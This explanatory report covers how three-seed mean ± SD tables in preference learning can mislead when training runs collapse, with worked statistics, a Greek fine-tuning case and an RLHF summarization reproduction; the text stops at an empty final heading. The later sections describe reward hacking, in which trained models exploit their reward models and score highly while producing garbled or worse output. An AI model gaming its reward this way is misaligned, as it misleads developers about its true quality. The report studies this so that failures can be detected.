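# Three-seed results in preference learning: what means and standard deviations hide when some training runs collapse

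## Preference learning, random seeds and the "mean ± SD" table

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it late in a model's training to make the model more helpful or better at following instructions, and researchers keep proposing new methods for it. To compare two methods, researchers usually train a model several times with each, often three, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A table then reports each method's mean score ± the standard deviation. This works well enough when all the runs score close together, but occasionally a run collapses and scores far below the others. The mean and standard deviation can then suggest an advantage that doesn't exist, hide a real one, or misstate how reliable a method is.

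### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better. For example, a labeller might read two summaries of a news article and pick one, without scoring either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare things far more consistently than they score them. The judge no longer has to be a person. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs used to train OLMo 3, an openly documented language model, and a heuristic produced another 125,000.

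Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs to train a model in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. They then fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards, as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*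 (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that the language model can serve as its own reward model. The reward of a response is, in effect, how much more probable the model makes it than a frozen copy of the starting model does. Training uses a fixed set of response pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Developers also combine DPO with reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 and its relative Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A common algorithm for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against other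 answers to the same prompt.

### What the seed changes

In this report, a run is one complete training of a model with one configuration and one seed. An arm is all the runs of one method in a comparison.

Many fine-tuning experiments freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The seed then sets the adapter's initial values and the order of the training examples, as both *DAGent* (2026) and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describe. RLHF adds more randomness. The reward model has a new output layer that also needs initial values, and the language model samples its responses during training, so chance affects which responses earn a reward. A DPO run that updates only existing weights has no new ones to initialize, so the seed affects it mainly through the order of the preference pairs.

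Order matters because each update starts from the weights the previous one left. Two runs that train on the same pairs in a different order therefore take different paths and may end with different weights. With reinforcement learning the difference can compound, since the model learns from responses it generated, and a slightly different model generates different ones. *SD-Search* (2026) reports that supervised training generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning does, but its own evidence is thin, with SDs of 0.007 and 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale over five seeds.

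Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical result either. According to *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, graphics processors can round numbers differently depending on how they schedule parallel work, and this can affect the result as much as a new random initialization.

Most of these differences are small, but some runs collapse, meaning they end far below the other runs of the same configuration. "Far" needs a stated threshold, such as 20 points below the configuration's median or anything below the score before training. The collapse rate is the share of a configuration's runs that fall below that threshold, so the same runs can have different collapse rates under different thresholds.

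### Four numbers that can follow a "±"

Three runs with similar scores are enough to show how the usual summaries are calculated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about models' knowledge rather than preference learning, reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three runs on a trivia benchmark. Their mean is 204.1 ÷ 3 = 68.03%. The runs deviate from it by +1.17, −0.33 and −0.83 points. The squared deviations are 1.361, 0.111 and 0.694, and the variance and standard deviation are calculated from their sum, 2.167.

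| Number after the "±" | Calculation | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation (SD) | √(2.167 ÷ 2) | 1.04 |
| Population SD | √(2.167 ÷ 3) | 0.85 |
| Standard error | 1.041 ÷ √3 | 0.60 |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 4.303 × 0.601 | 2.59 |

Both SDs measure how far individual runs spread around their average. The population SD divides by the number of runs, n, and is appropriate when only these runs are of interest. The sample SD divides by n − 1, because the runs are a sample of all the runs the researchers could have made, and scores lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown true mean. Even so, the sample SD tends to be too low when there are few runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) simulated bell-shaped scores and found that it was about 6% too low on average with five runs. The standard formula for this bias gives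 11% with three runs.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the sample SD divided by √n. It shrinks as runs are added, while the SD approaches the method's true spread. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. With many runs, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the mean. With three runs, the SD is so uncertain that the multiplier rises to 4.303, provided the scores follow a bell curve. Here the interval runs from 65.4% to 70.6%. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given ±1.18 percentage points, less than half the correct width.

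So the same three runs can appear as 68.0 ± 0.60 or as 68.0 ± 2.59, and both are correct. Usage in the literature varies this much. The "±" in *PRIOR* (2026) is a sample SD, while the tables of *RL-IF* (2026) give standard errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, shades some of its plots by SD and others by 95% confidence interval, each time over ten runs. Software can also change the reported SD. The Python library NumPy divides by n by default instead of n − 1, which makes little difference with a thousand values but makes the SD 18% smaller with three.

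These papers at least label their numbers. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at charts published by AI companies and found that most error bars were standard errors and that many had no clear label. The University of Edinburgh notes warn students of the same ambiguity in research papers. One arm in *PRIOR* scored 67.47 with an SD of 1.08 over three seeds. Without the label, a reader could take the 1.08 for a standard error, multiply it by √3 and conclude that single runs have an SD of 1.87 points.

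NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, asks authors to say which of the two they report. In its checklist, as reproduced in *DyJR* (2026), it also warns against using symmetric error bars for skewed results, because the bars can extend to impossible values such as a negative error rate. Results from an arm with one collapsed run are skewed in this way.

### Questions, answers and training

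A label such as "standard error" still does not identify the source of the variation. A benchmark score is uncertain for three separate reasons: the test includes only a sample of the possible questions, the model samples its answers at random, and another training run could have produced a different model.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the first two using an identity from probability theory. The total variance is the variance between questions plus the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. Suppose two models each score 50% on a test of 100 questions. Model A always solves the same half of the questions and never the other half, while model B has an even chance on every question. Both scores have a standard error of five points. For B, all of it comes from answer sampling, so averaging many attempts would shrink it. A scores exactly 50%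 every time it takes the test, but another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have given 45% or 55%, so only a longer test would reduce its standard error.

Training adds a third source of variation, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures as the SD of the final scores of several models trained with the same configuration and different seeds. Its size relative to the other two sources varies a good deal. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), re-scoring unchanged models with new sampling seeds gave SDs of 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 on a set of 30, and three separate trainings differed by a similar amount, 0.3 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the benchmark of 1,000 questions implied a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and training variance was roughly twice as large. The model always chose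 its most probable next word in those tests, so answer sampling could not have contributed. The researchers had been treating some differences between recipes as real even though they were smaller than the difference between two runs of one recipe.

The usual three-seed table covers only part of this variation. All its runs are tested on the same questions, so the SD combines variation from training and answer sampling but leaves out variation from the choice of questions, an omission that Wang criticizes. An error bar calculated from the questions describes one finished model and does not show whether a second training run would work as well. Collapse happens during training, so only more training runs can show how often it occurs. A longer test or more sampled answers would measure a collapsed model more precisely.

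### The worry about too few runs

Doubts about small numbers of runs are older than preference-trained chatbots. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues with simulated robots and Atari games, people chose the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward model learned from these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained on its output. The published curves average five runs each for the robots and three for Atari, except that every curve based on real human feedback is a single run. The averaged curves used either the task's true reward or a program that answered the comparisons in a person's place. Christiano and colleagues note that training on learned rewards tended to be "less stable and higher variance", which makes the single runs hard to interpret. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. They suggest that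 short clips of Qbert confuse people, which may be right, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the cause was confusing clips or an unlucky seed.

Later the same year, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much seeds alone could distort a comparison. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with one algorithm (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO) and one set of settings, changing only the seed. They then split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread within the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken literally, this p-value means that chance would produce so large a gap about once in 600 tries.

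That p-value comes from t-tests averaged over the whole course of training, so it does not test the final scores. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Even the most lopsided division therefore turns up in 0.8% of random splits, so the event cannot have been as rare as 0.0016 suggests. Colas and colleagues ran a cleaner version with a different algorithm. They compared final performance in two groups of five runs and got p = 0.031, even though both groups came from the same program. They also repeatedly drew random groups from a pool of 42 runs. With five runs per group, the t-test gave false alarms somewhat more often than the nominal 5%. They thought this was probably because the scores seemed to be bimodal, with two clusters of outcomes where the test assumes one.

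False alarms as large as the one in the 2017 split are therefore unusual, though the risk of a false alarm is higher than the test's nominal rate. The size of the spread does not generalize to language models, because those robots learned from random initial weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already works. But with any method whose results vary enough between runs, one group of runs can appear to outperform another group of the same method.

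Henderson and colleagues also listed how many runs seven earlier papers had used. Most had used only three to five, and two had averaged only their best runs, which leaves any collapsed runs out of the reported results.

Cost is the main reason papers use so few seeds. An Atari run in 2017 took Christiano and colleagues about a day and $25 of computing, but *Signal and Noise* lists retraining language models under different seeds among the measurements that are too expensive at large scale. *Focal Reward* (2026) gives computing cost as the reason for not repeating all its reinforcement learning runs. The NeurIPS guidelines (2022) accept expense as a reason for leaving out error bars. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) says more bluntly that "corners are cut".

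No statistical rule sets the number of runs at three. Two runs are enough to calculate an SD, and a third at least gives a majority when the first two disagree. Comparing two methods with ten runs per method instead of three takes 20 training runs instead of 6, but if the spread stays the same, the standard error of each mean falls by a factor of only 1.8.

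## Three identical fine-tuning runs, one of which collapsed

Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos, at Sophea AI in Athens, spent several weeks trying to improve a Greek-language model before they checked how much its score depended on the seed. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, published in August 2026, they trained one configuration three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked examples rather than preference learning, so the size and frequency of the drop don't carry over to DPO or RLHF, but the arithmetic of means and standard deviations does, because it uses only the scores.

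### One configuration, three seeds

The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 36 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted it to reason in Greek instead of English. They trained an adapter on about 59,000 questions with reasoning written in Greek, then tested the adapted model on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. The overall score is the average of the three subject scores.

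| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Most of the drop came from logic, where losing about 20 points lowers the three-subject average by almost 7. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the success rates on the three kinds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one case in which changing only the seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% and left the other two rates unchanged. The model had started to answer "unknown" instead. A shift of that size lowers the logic score by 22 points and the overall average by 7.5, about what the collapsed run lost. They interpret the shift as a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of reasoning ability, and the numbers are consistent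 with that. Another problem is that 175 of the original 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data, and removing them changed individual models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points.

The 68.7 is 7.5 points below the median, so it counts as a collapse under this section's threshold of 5 points but not under one of 20. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, rather than ordinary variation between runs. The scores give this some support, since three runs drawn from a bell curve would split this sharply into a close pair and a distant third only about 4% of the time. But the rate is close to a guess, because one collapse in three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The cause is also uncertain. Models like this one route each token through a few of many sub-networks,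 and a different seed may change the routes used in training, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos didn't test a model without such routing.

### The conclusions that fell, and one that didn't

Until then they had trained each recipe only once. The best of 15 fine-tuned models scored 76.5, slightly below the original model's 77.2. They blamed the data and built five more training corpora. The seed test then showed a range of 7.7 points, larger than any effect they had inferred from single runs, so five conclusions they had already written down no longer held.

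Their work on data selection shows how this happened. They rated the training examples for signs of real thinking, such as backtracking, and kept the top 15,607. A model trained on these scored 69.5, the same as one trained on all 62,562. Only later did they train a model on 15,607 examples picked at random, and it scored 69.0. They had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than two points, but they concluded that selection had no effect.

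That conclusion goes too far in the other direction. The seed test removed the evidence that selection helps, but it didn't provide evidence that selection doesn't help, because each of those scores also comes from a single run. If runs have an SD of 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has an SD of 4.4 × √2 = 6.2 points, so a gap of half a point is compatible with selection helping or hurting by ten points.

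Knopov and Shvai (2026) address this inference in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers have to set a margin in advance and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside it. Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and found them within 0.006 of each other on a detection score between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.01, the test still failed to show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that it had only about a 3% chance of succeeding. Even if the two methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs of each.

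Some of the Greek results held up. The reasoning was entirely in Greek under all three seeds, and its median length was 132, 148 and 152 words. The language measure was at its ceiling, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos admit, so it had little room to vary. They consider length the stronger evidence of stability. Yet the gap between the lowest and highest seeds was 14% of the average for length, compared with 10% for accuracy. Length is still informative because the effect was so large. The original model used a median of 1,010 words and never reasoned in Greek, and a spread of 20 words between seeds can't explain a change like that. For accuracy, the seeds span 7.7 points, while the best fine-tuned model differs from the original by less than a point. Not every measure of behaviour was stable, as the last column of the table shows.

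One accuracy effect still held. Six runs trained only on the reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine runs trained on those examples and then on a mix that included some 59,000 ordinary conversational examples averaged 66.7. The 6.9-point gap is smaller than the 7.7-point range between single runs, but that range is the wrong comparison because averages vary less than single runs. With an SD of 4.4, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 × √(1/6 + 1/9) = 2.3 points, a third of the gap.

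Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a permutation test, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. The test relabels the 15 scores in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. There are 5,005 ways to choose six runs out of fifteen, and their p-value of 0.0008 corresponds to four of them. The six reasoning-only runs include the three seed runs, so the test includes the collapsed run. That run narrowed the gap, because the other five averaged 74.6.

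The p-value overstates the certainty. Without the contaminated logic questions, the gap shrinks to 5.3 points and p rises to 0.0164. The 15 runs were also left over from earlier work and used different versions of the corpus. Relabelling runs only within the same version leaves 16 arrangements, and the real one ranks second, giving a p of 0.125. The lowest possible p on that test is 0.0625, so it has little power to confirm or refute the effect. The order was reversed on OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, 62.5 against 68.1, with one run each. The effect is probably real for the Qwen model, but part of it comes from formatting, because the two-phase models left out the requested answer line 33% to 40% of the time.

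### What the three scores can support

The mean of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 is 73.8, which is 2.4 points from the nearest run. The deviations from the mean are +2.43, −5.07 and +2.63. Their squares sum to 38.5, two-thirds of which comes from the collapsed run, and the sample SD is 4.4 points. The two good runs have an SD of 0.14, so "73.8 ± 4.4" describes neither a typical successful run nor the collapsed one.

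The median, 76.2, has the opposite defect, since it would be the same if the collapsed run had scored zero. The interquartile mean, discussed later for larger sets of runs, also discards extremes.

The standard error is 4.39 ÷ √3 = 2.53 points, and the multiplier for three runs is 4.303, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 73.8 ± 10.9, or 62.9 to 84.7. Because the interval is symmetric, its upper end is more than eight points above the best of the three runs, even though the only unusual score was a low one.

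The SD is even less certain than the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the sum of squared deviations divided by the true variance follows a chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for three runs, and 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. The 95% confidence interval for the true SD therefore extends from about 0.52 to 6.3 times the calculated SD. For a calculated SD of 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

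### How many runs a comparison needs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then worked out how many runs they should have made. The standard formula for the number of runs per arm is

n ≈ 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the SD between runs and Δ is the difference that researchers want to be able to detect. The z-values come from the bell curve. A 5% risk of a false alarm gives z_α/2 = 1.96, and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference gives z_β = 1.28. With σ = 4.4, their largest effect from a single comparison, 6.3 points, needs 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 ÷ 6.3)² = 10.2, so 11 runs per arm. An effect of 3.2 points needs 40. They couldn't afford either.

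Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. With an SD of 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm. A 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. The formula squares the difference, so halving it quadruples the number of runs. It also squares the SD, so a more consistent training setup takes much less computing. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing weights in 4 bits cut the SD to about a third and reduced the required runs from 56 to six or seven.

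These counts are less precise than they look, because the formula treats σ as known. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take 3 runs per arm at the low end of the Greek study's interval for σ and about 400 at the high end. In a 2018 example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison that needed 17 runs per arm appeared to need only 7 because a pilot of five runs happened to give too low an SD. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance, which substantially reduced the shortfall in their experiments.

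Assuming normality leaves out the possibility that there may be a second cluster of scores that the pilot missed, and neither fix fully corrects this. Suppose seed 43 had scored 76.3. The three runs would have had an SD of 0.1 points, and the formula would have given a sample size of 0.2 runs per arm to detect a one-point gain. Using an upper bound raises the SD to about 0.6, but if one run in three falls by 7.6 points, the true SD is about 3.6. No formula can predict a collapse from three healthy scores, though a larger pilot is more likely to include one.

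### Why a single collapse gives t = 1

In the simplest comparison that a collapse can distort, all three runs of a new method score h, while two runs of the baseline score h and the third collapses to h − D. Apart from the collapse, the methods are equally good.

- The baseline's mean is h − D/3, so the new method leads by D/3.
- The baseline's runs deviate from their mean by D/3, D/3 and −2D/3. The squares add up to 2D²/3.
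- Dividing by 2 gives a variance of D²/3, and so an SD of D/√3.
- Dividing the SD by √3 gives a standard error of D/3. The new method's runs are identical and add nothing to it.

The t-value is the lead divided by its standard error. Both equal D/3, so the t-value is 1. For the Greek scores, against a steady arm at 76.3, the midpoint of the two good runs, the lead and its standard error would both be 2.53 points.

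D cancels, so a collapse of 70 points gives the same t as a collapse of 7. A t-value of 1 is far from significant. With three runs per arm, the ordinary t-test requires 2.78 and gives p = 0.37. Welch's version, which allows the arms to have different spreads, requires 4.30 here and gives p = 0.42. Adding runs doesn't help if they all succeed. With one collapse in ten runs, the lead and its standard error are both D/10, so t is still 1. Two collapses in three runs only raise t to 2, and with ten runs per arm, it takes four collapses to reach significance.

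The means alone therefore show an advantage of 2.5 points, but a t-test finds no significant difference. That result is reasonable for three runs, though it is easy to mistake for evidence that the methods are equally reliable. The t-test compares average scores, whereas the open question is how often each method fails. Tests on collapse counts, discussed later with the distillation results, address that question directly.

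When the new method is truly better, a collapse in the baseline also makes its lead look bigger but weakens the evidence for it. If the new method's steady runs beat the baseline's healthy runs by g points, the lead grows to g + D/3 and t becomes 1 + 3g/D. To pass Welch's test, g has to be at least 1.1 times D, which means a true gain of 8.4 points after a collapse of 7.6 points. If the better method collapses instead, its lead shrinks to g − D/3, so a collapse of the same size reduces a true gain of 2.5 points to about zero in the table.

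Other tests don't make a comparison of three runs reliable. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran several tests on simulated scores. When the scores formed two clusters and the methods differed by two SDs, Welch's test found the difference in 30% of three-run comparisons, compared with 37% when the scores were bell-shaped. A rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, never found it, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways and the test's two-sided p-value therefore can't go below 0.1. The two simulated clusters were equally common, so the simulation is a poor match for rare collapses. Colas and colleagues advise researchers with fewer than ten runs to plot every run's learning curve as well as the average. The equivalent in a table is to print all three scores.

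The depth of a collapse, D, also cancels when calculating how many runs a comparison needs, as it did in the t = 1 result. If a method collapses at rate p, it loses pD points on average and its runs have an SD of D × √(p(1 − p)). Detecting the difference between its mean and that of a steady method then takes (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1 − p)/p runs per arm. That is 21 runs per arm for a collapse rate of one in three, 42 for 20% and 95 for 10%.

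### How often three runs miss the problem

If each run collapses with probability p, three independent runs all avoid collapse with probability (1 − p)³. Suppose two methods have the same collapse rate and the same score when a run doesn't collapse. The chance that none of the new method's three runs collapse while at least one of the baseline's three does is (1 − p)³ × (1 − (1 − p)³).

| Collapse rate of both methods | Three runs show no collapse | Clean new method, damaged baseline |
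|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 25.0% |
| 1 in 3 | 29.6% | 20.9% |

At a collapse rate of 20%, the new method would appear better by at least D/3, with a much smaller SD, in a quarter of all such comparisons, even though the methods are identical. Another quarter would show the reverse. If researchers publish the first result but keep working on the method after the second, most of the errors that reach the literature will favor new methods.

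These rates are assumptions, but collapse can be more frequent. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports five collapses in eight runs of identical code. Those runs trained world models, networks that learn to predict what an agent's actions will lead to, so the figure isn't an estimate for preference learning. The same eight seeds produced no collapses on another task, and one seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another, so the collapse rate can depend on the task and hardware as well as the method.

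The opposite error is to mistake a fragile method for a safe one. Suppose the baseline always scores about 76.3, and the new method scores 77.3 when it works but collapses in one run out of five, losing 7.6 points. Its long-run average is 77.3 − 1.5 = 75.8, half a point below the baseline. Yet in 51% of three-run experiments no run collapses, and the table shows 77.3 ± 0.1 against 76.3 ± 0.1. The t-value is about 12, so the gain is statistically significant. The gain is real for runs that succeed, but anyone who trains the model once has a 20% chance of ending up with 69.7.

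Three runs without a collapse are weak evidence that a method is stable, because a method that collapses 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of producing them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, researchers need 8 runs if the collapse rate is one in three, 14 if it is 20%, and 29 if it is 10%.

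## An RLHF reproduction that published its failed seeds

In 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced that work with openly available models and repeated each stage of training with four seeds. Two of their twelve PPO runs failed, and they published those along with the rest. Unlike the Greek fine-tuning runs, these come from preference learning itself. The training reward concealed the failures, because both failed runs earned more reward than the runs that worked.

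### One round of PPO

The PPO stage starts from the fine-tuned language model and the finished reward model, and repeats the same steps:

1. The language model reads a batch of 512 posts and samples a summary of each.
2. The reward model reads each post with its summary and outputs a score, r. A summary that never reaches an end marker gets a fixed score of −1.
3. The training code subtracts a penalty for drift. The penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more probable the summary is under the current model than under the starting model.
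4. A value model, a further network, predicts the reward to expect at each token. The advantage, A, measures how much better or worse things turned out than predicted.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

Averaged over many summaries, the log ratio in step 3 is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical. PPO therefore tries to maximize

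R = r − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05.

PPO also limits the size of each update. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it, the objective for that token is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range, and ε was 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still gains nothing. But this limit applies to one batch at a time. The reproduction sampled a million summaries per run, or about 1,950 batches, and small steps in one direction add up. Only the KL penalty restrains the total drift, and a high enough score from the reward model can outweigh it.

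### Two failures among four small models

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using the seeds 44413, 55513, 66613 and 77713. GPT-3.5 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of these comparisons. Two of the four 1B runs won less than 20%, so they count as collapsed under a 20% threshold. In discussing the results, Huang and colleagues identify these two runs by their KL divergence, about 50 and 85, not by seed number.

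Those are large values for such short texts. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 50 means that the trained model gave each token it wrote, on average, at least 2.6 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The factor is 5 for a KL of 85. The drift penalties were 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points and 0.05 × 85 = 4.25 points, and the reward model's scores were high enough to outweigh them. Huang and colleagues read the summaries and found whole sentences with no spaces between words.

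Reward model accuracy did not predict that half of the 1B runs would fail. The four 1B reward models picked the human-preferred summary 62.8% of the time, with an SD of 0.2 points between seeds. Their agreement with GPT-3.5 was more of a warning, at close to 40%, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% for the 2.8B reward models and 77% for the 6.9B ones. A policy (the language model under training) optimized for such a reward can easily end up producing summaries that GPT-3.5 rates poorly. That may explain why the failures happened at the smallest size, but not why only two of the four runs failed. Each seed number is shared by a supervised model, a reward model and a PPO model, so the difference could have arisen at any stage. The learning rate may also have contributed, since the reproduction used one rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had tuned it separately for each stage.

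Huang and colleagues plotted win rates for individual seeds, so the failed runs are easy to find. An appendix repeats the comparison by summary length for every seed and model size, and they caution in the caption that some of the curves come from over-optimized models. They also released the trained models and the training logs. If they had reported only a mean and standard deviation for the 1B models, readers would have seen a mediocre average with a wide spread, and could not have told whether two runs had failed or all four were erratic.

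Four runs still give a poor estimate of the collapse rate. With two failures in four runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 7% to 93%. The larger models may not be safer, either. If two failures had landed at random among the twelve runs, both would have been in 1B runs 9% of the time (6 of 66 cases). With only three of the four 1B seeds, the paper would have reported one failure or two, depending on which seed was missing.

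### How a run goes wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores are least reliable for text unlike any of them. PPO trains the policy to get higher scores, so the policy can end up producing such text even if no human would write it. Once an odd pattern scores well, each update makes it more common. The KL divergence rises and the responses become more alike, while the reward model's scores stay high.

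In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) had described this a year earlier, calling it "pattern collapse". They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese conversations with a standard version of PPO. The training loss stabilized and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 saw the responses improve to match. The collapsed model gave uniformly longer answers. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model, fell as the model settled into fixed patterns. The summarization models couldn't have failed by writing at length, because their output was limited to 53 tokens and unfinished text received a fixed score.

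Zheng and colleagues recommended watching KL divergence, response length and perplexity in addition to reward. None of these is conclusive alone. Length and perplexity shifted early in training under every variant of PPO they tried, including the stable ones. Some variants also looked stable only at first. With tight limits on the reward, training initially held steady, but the warning signs kept rising, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that longer training would lead to the same collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy (too little randomness in the choice of words) kept training stable for long. A set of short runs without a collapse may therefore be weak evidence about longer runs, however many seeds it includes. Their experiments compare settings, though, and a setting that fails under every seed is a different problem from an occasional bad run.

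Drift isn't harmful from the start. As KL grows, true quality usually rises before it falls, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a simple curve for this:

true reward = d₀ + d₁√KL − d₂ × KL

Here d₀ is the quality of the starting model, and d₁ and d₂ are positive constants fitted to data. Quality peaks at √KL = d₁/(2d₂), where the derivative is zero. The two KL terms cancel at √KL = d₁/d₂, which is twice as large, so the KL is four times as large. On this curve, a run that drifts to four times the best KL has lost everything it gained, and one that goes further ends up worse than the starting model. The curve differs between optimization methods. Quality under DPO can rise and fall in the same way, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

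### When the failed run has the best reward

Whether a run has collapsed can depend on the metric. The two 1B runs had the worst judged win rates in their group but were ahead on training reward. To see how this can affect a three-seed table, consider a hypothetical case in which two methods are equally good, except that one run of the new method exploits its reward model.

| Metric | Baseline runs | New method's runs | Difference in means |
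|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Judged win rate | 55%, 55%, 55% | 55%, 55%, 18% | −12.3 points |

The new method appears 25% better by reward. The gain isn't significant, because the t-value is only 1, as it is with any single outlier of this kind, but a table of means would still rank the new method first. Choosing the best seed by reward would be worse, because it would select the collapsed model for release.

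Rewards from different seeds may not be on the same scale. The average score varied between seeds with an SD of 0.94 points for the 1B reward models and 2.39 points for the 2.8B reward models. Huang and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. This gives the models a common zero point, but one point can still represent a larger improvement under one reward model than under another.

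Later work has found the same divergence outside PPO summarization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that it persists across training methods and model sizes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), models trained on medical questions were rewarded for satisfying lists of written criteria. The "gold" score, which represents actual quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

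*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a faster example, from a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. The model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL at step 45 was only about 0.007, so a small KL doesn't guarantee that a run is healthy. Reusing another paper's alarm threshold also requires checking how it defines KL, since some researchers add KL up over a whole response and others average it per token.

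The usual remedy is an independent measure of quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, among other checks. A judge model is a practical substitute, though it has its own biases. Huang and colleagues found that their models' win rates rose with summary length, which could mean that the judge, GPT-3.5, was biased toward longer summaries or that those summaries were better. Such a bias cannot account for a win rate below 20% and sentences without spaces.

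### Failed runs in later papers

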